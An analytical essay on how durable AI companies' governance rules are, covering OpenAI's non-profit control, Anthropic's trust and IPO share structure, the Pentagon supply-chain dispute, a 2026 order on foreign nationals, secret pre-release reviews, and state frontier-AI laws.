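AI companies now have large businesses to defend, but they wrote some of their rules when they had almost none. Since 2023, investors, employees, the Pentagon and the White House have all challenged such rules. Three years of cases can show that a rule breaks quickly but not that one lasts for decades, especially since the same few American companies have led the field throughout.

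### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment. The non-profit's board controlled the company and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the non-profit.

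On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do so. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was due to hold a sale of staff shares soon, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

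Engineers and suppliers can restrain a chief executive by jointly refusing to cooperate, but at OpenAI they used that power to bring one back. Each signature on the staff letter made it safer for the next person to sign, and Microsoft's offer of jobs meant that nobody would be out of work. The board kept its legal power afterwards, but everyone now knew how little it could do with that power if the staff and the main supplier opposed it.

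In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control and give the non-profit shares instead. Investors wanted a more conventional company, and SoftBank, one of the largest, could cut its funding by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival, sued to stop the change, but in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage, because they supervise charities and their assets. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed a revised restructuring that October.

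The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the plan took effect, so the two are unlikely to clash. The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, but the plan removed the caps on investors' profits.

How much OpenAI's non-profit foundation lost depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose the caps had limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old rule and would receive $260 billion under the new one. If it paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the old rule and would receive $2.6 trillion under the new one. The two rules would give it the same amount at a payout of about $1.35 trillion. These figures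 exclude later share sales and a warrant that could increase the foundation's stake, but the old rule was clearly worth most if AI became enormously profitable, and OpenAI dropped it before that could happen.

### Anthropic's trust after the share sale

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and tried a different design. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a growing number of its directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a form that lets directors weigh the company's mission and the interests of people it affects alongside profit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

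Critics doubted that the trust could do anything investors disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The company kept its promise to let the trust choose a majority of the board by 2027. In a forum comment, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's announcement that Vas Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave directors chosen by the trust a majority.

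Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filing with the securities regulator describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders together | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
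| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |

Investors therefore gained very little control from the share sale. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders even if they all vote together, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. A pension fund with 1 percent of the Class A shares has about half a percent of the general votes and no say over the directors the trust chooses.

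The trust is less secure against the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. An employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic has given its staff, in writing, part of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised when they overruled their board by threatening to leave. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trust considered dangerous, the employees might have the deciding vote.

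The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

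Under the filing, the founders' special share disappears once most of them have left. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, which makes a takeover slower. Even if someone who doesn't share the mission gets hold of the trust's stock, the directors must still follow the company's public benefit purpose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only once most of the founders have left, which he thinks will happen well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world. By then, the founders may have already made the most important decisions.

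Suppliers also have influence, which the table doesn't show. Google and Amazon can't vote their Class N shares on general matters, but Anthropic needs their data centres. According to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses all the capacity. No public dispute has yet shown whether the trust, the founders or these suppliers would win.

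### Limits on military use

Anthropic's terms of use prohibit some kinds of surveillance. In 2025 the company refused to make exceptions for contractors working with federal law enforcement, according to *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025). Officials complained that the policy didn't define domestic surveillance precisely. They couldn't easily switch to another model, because in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work.

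The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic make Claude available for "all legal purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under an authority normally reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

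Anthropic sued in two courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington because the 2018 law behind the designation sends challenges there. The courts then disagreed, according to *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (Washington Examiner, 2026). On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and criticised the Pentagon at length. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, although it agreed that the case needed a quick decision.

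The result was a partial ban. Anthropic could keep working with other federal agencies but not with the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. Defence contractors could use Claude, except in their work for the Pentagon. Both rulings were temporary and left the main legal question open. When the Washington court heard arguments on 19 May, two of its three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon maintains that the label still applies. Emil Michael, one of its undersecretaries, said so publicly after a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

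Anthropic kept its limits and could afford to do so. The Pentagon contract at risk was worth $200 million, about 1 percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports for the first half of 2026. The same limits would have cost a company that depended on military sales much more. The government was also easier to resist because it wanted something from Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model while the Pentagon was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security.

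Whether the limits restrained the government is less clear, because it could buy from other companies. A limit in one company's terms of use mostly determines which company gets the contract. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in 2024, and Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, though it said the agreement contained similar limits. As in Weingast's game, the government could press one company while the others stood by. If all the leading developers had agreed in advance on one clearly worded limit, the Pentagon would have had no other leading developer to buy from.

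### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

Three months after the supply-chain designation, the government went beyond choosing its own suppliers and restricted who else could use a model. On 12 June it told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use three days earlier.

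The US order didn't require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), but it covered foreigners everywhere, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) counts nineteen days of shutdown, including the first.

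Until then, an unwritten rule had generally let a developer that hosted a model decide who could use it. Anthropic got its models back, but the government had shown that a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to override that rule.

The order may also make the next one easier to follow. Guidance from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A company that builds such controls can obey a similar order within hours and keep serving Americans. That would spare most of its customers, but it would also remove one of the government's main reasons to hesitate, since an order that cuts off only foreigners annoys far fewer voters. The controls could also last much longer than the brief emergency measure that prompted them.

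### Reviews that companies can't see coming

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. It works roughly as follows, according to De Mooy and Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*:

1. Officials from the NSA and other agencies design a test of a model's hacking ability and keep it classified.
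2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model is powerful enough to be covered.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to thirty days before release.

The order doesn't force companies to take part. De Mooy thinks they probably cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. The June shutdown makes that plausible, since losing a model after customers rely on it is usually worse than releasing it a month late. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted release that summer.

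By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The system is therefore already affecting what companies release, although Congress never voted on it.

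One argument for some secrecy is that a published test would show adversaries which kinds of attack the government can detect. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the practical use of early access is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. De Mooy accepts that reviews before release are reasonable, but she argues that the government could publish the threshold and keep only the tests secret. Export rules included public thresholds for decades, such as how long an encryption key could be before a product needed a licence.

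A public threshold and time limit would also give companies a focal point for objecting together if the government held back one company's model without explanation. With secret rules, companies can't tell whether the government is punishing a critic or has found a real danger. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress, so legislators may not know either.

De Mooy warns that this informal process could become the permanent way of governing advanced AI. That is plausible, since officials and companies are already building routines around it. But an executive order is easier to undo than most rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

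### A request to pause research

In late 2026 the administration reportedly asked AI companies to pause work on the mathematics behind encryption, which no order had required. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress in this area. None of them had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked for the pause partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

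On 2 December the NSA publicly urged agencies to move to newer encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

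AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement to mean that the companies appeared to be continuing their tests. But the statement defends such research in general and doesn't specify what either company is doing now. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

But they went along with the government on secrecy. They consulted it on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. This may be weak evidence of state power, since a company whose systems rely on the same encryption has good reasons to keep a weakness secret. A pause would have been a better test, because only the government clearly wanted one.

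### State laws and the White House Accord

No law backed the NSA's request. Three states have passed laws that bind developers of the most advanced models, while the White House has relied on voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

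| Rule | Starts | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

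Opponents won many of their concessions before these laws passed. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and SB 53 was its milder successor. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor negotiated this down to $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A fine of that size can't deter a large developer by itself, so the laws depend more on employees, journalists and courts being able to compare a company's published framework with what the company does.

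Under the Accord, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to have auditors more than a year before Illinois requires them. Illinois may have made this easier to promise, since any company its law covers would have had to hire auditors anyway. But a company that leaves the Accord breaks no law, and a new president might have no interest in it. The state laws are harder to remove because a president can't repeal them, so an opponent would have to persuade three legislatures, win in court or get Congress to override them.

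Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. None of the three laws had been signed by then, so the vote can't show that passing them made them harder to override. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a national standard to replace many of them.

A year later the proposals in Congress are different, and none of the three major bills described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

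State laws could have contributed to this change by altering what companies want. Suppose that following three different state laws costs a developer $30 million a year, and that a single federal law with the same protections would cost it $15 million. The developer would oppose the federal law if there were no state laws, but it would save $15 million by supporting a federal law that replaced them. It would save the full $30 million if the federal law replaced them and required nothing. State laws therefore give companies a reason to want a federal law, but they don't ensure that the law will be strong. Under the current proposals, a developer would still have to obey the stricter state rules, so it would save much less.

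Politics explains the bills at least as well. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which candidates of both parties had criticised AI. Congress can still constitutionally override the states. The early laws only make that politically harder, because repealing protections that people already have attracts more opposition than never passing them.

### Buying a share of the power

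Laws and charters are meant to restrain whoever controls an AI company. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting more people own such companies. In the model he considers, ordinary companies develop AGI under government oversight, and investors anywhere in the world can buy their shares. He compares this with a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with international bodies modelled on CERN or Intelsat.

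One attraction of share ownership is that it requires no new institution. Courts have centuries of experience with shareholders' rights, and a foreign government can buy shares without negotiating a treaty. Countries that own part of the leading company would also have less reason to sabotage it, because they would share in its success.

Anthropic's public offering shows how far ordinary share ownership still is from that. The company sold 980 million shares, and the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value after the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion. At the closing price, the shares sold to the public were worth only about 5 percent of that. New investors mainly get a claim on the proceeds, because the founders' special share and the trust keep them from gaining much control, and only people or governments with money to spare can buy in. Anthropic's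 filing assigns another 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, which could spread some of the gains more widely.

A more serious objection is that the government where the company is based could seize it. Foreign owners might deter this by threatening to seize the country's assets abroad. Suppose they own 40 percent of a company worth $2 trillion. The government would gain $800 billion by taking their shares, but if they could seize $1 trillion of assets in return, it would lose more than it gained. If the company grows to $20 trillion, the foreign stake is worth $8 trillion, and a threat to seize the same $1 trillion of assets is far too small. Bostrom's plan would therefore be most vulnerable to seizure if AI became as valuable as he thinks it might.

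A government could also tax away most of a company's profits, or require a licence for every important decision, without taking anyone's shares. The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models but left foreign investors' stakes in the company untouched.
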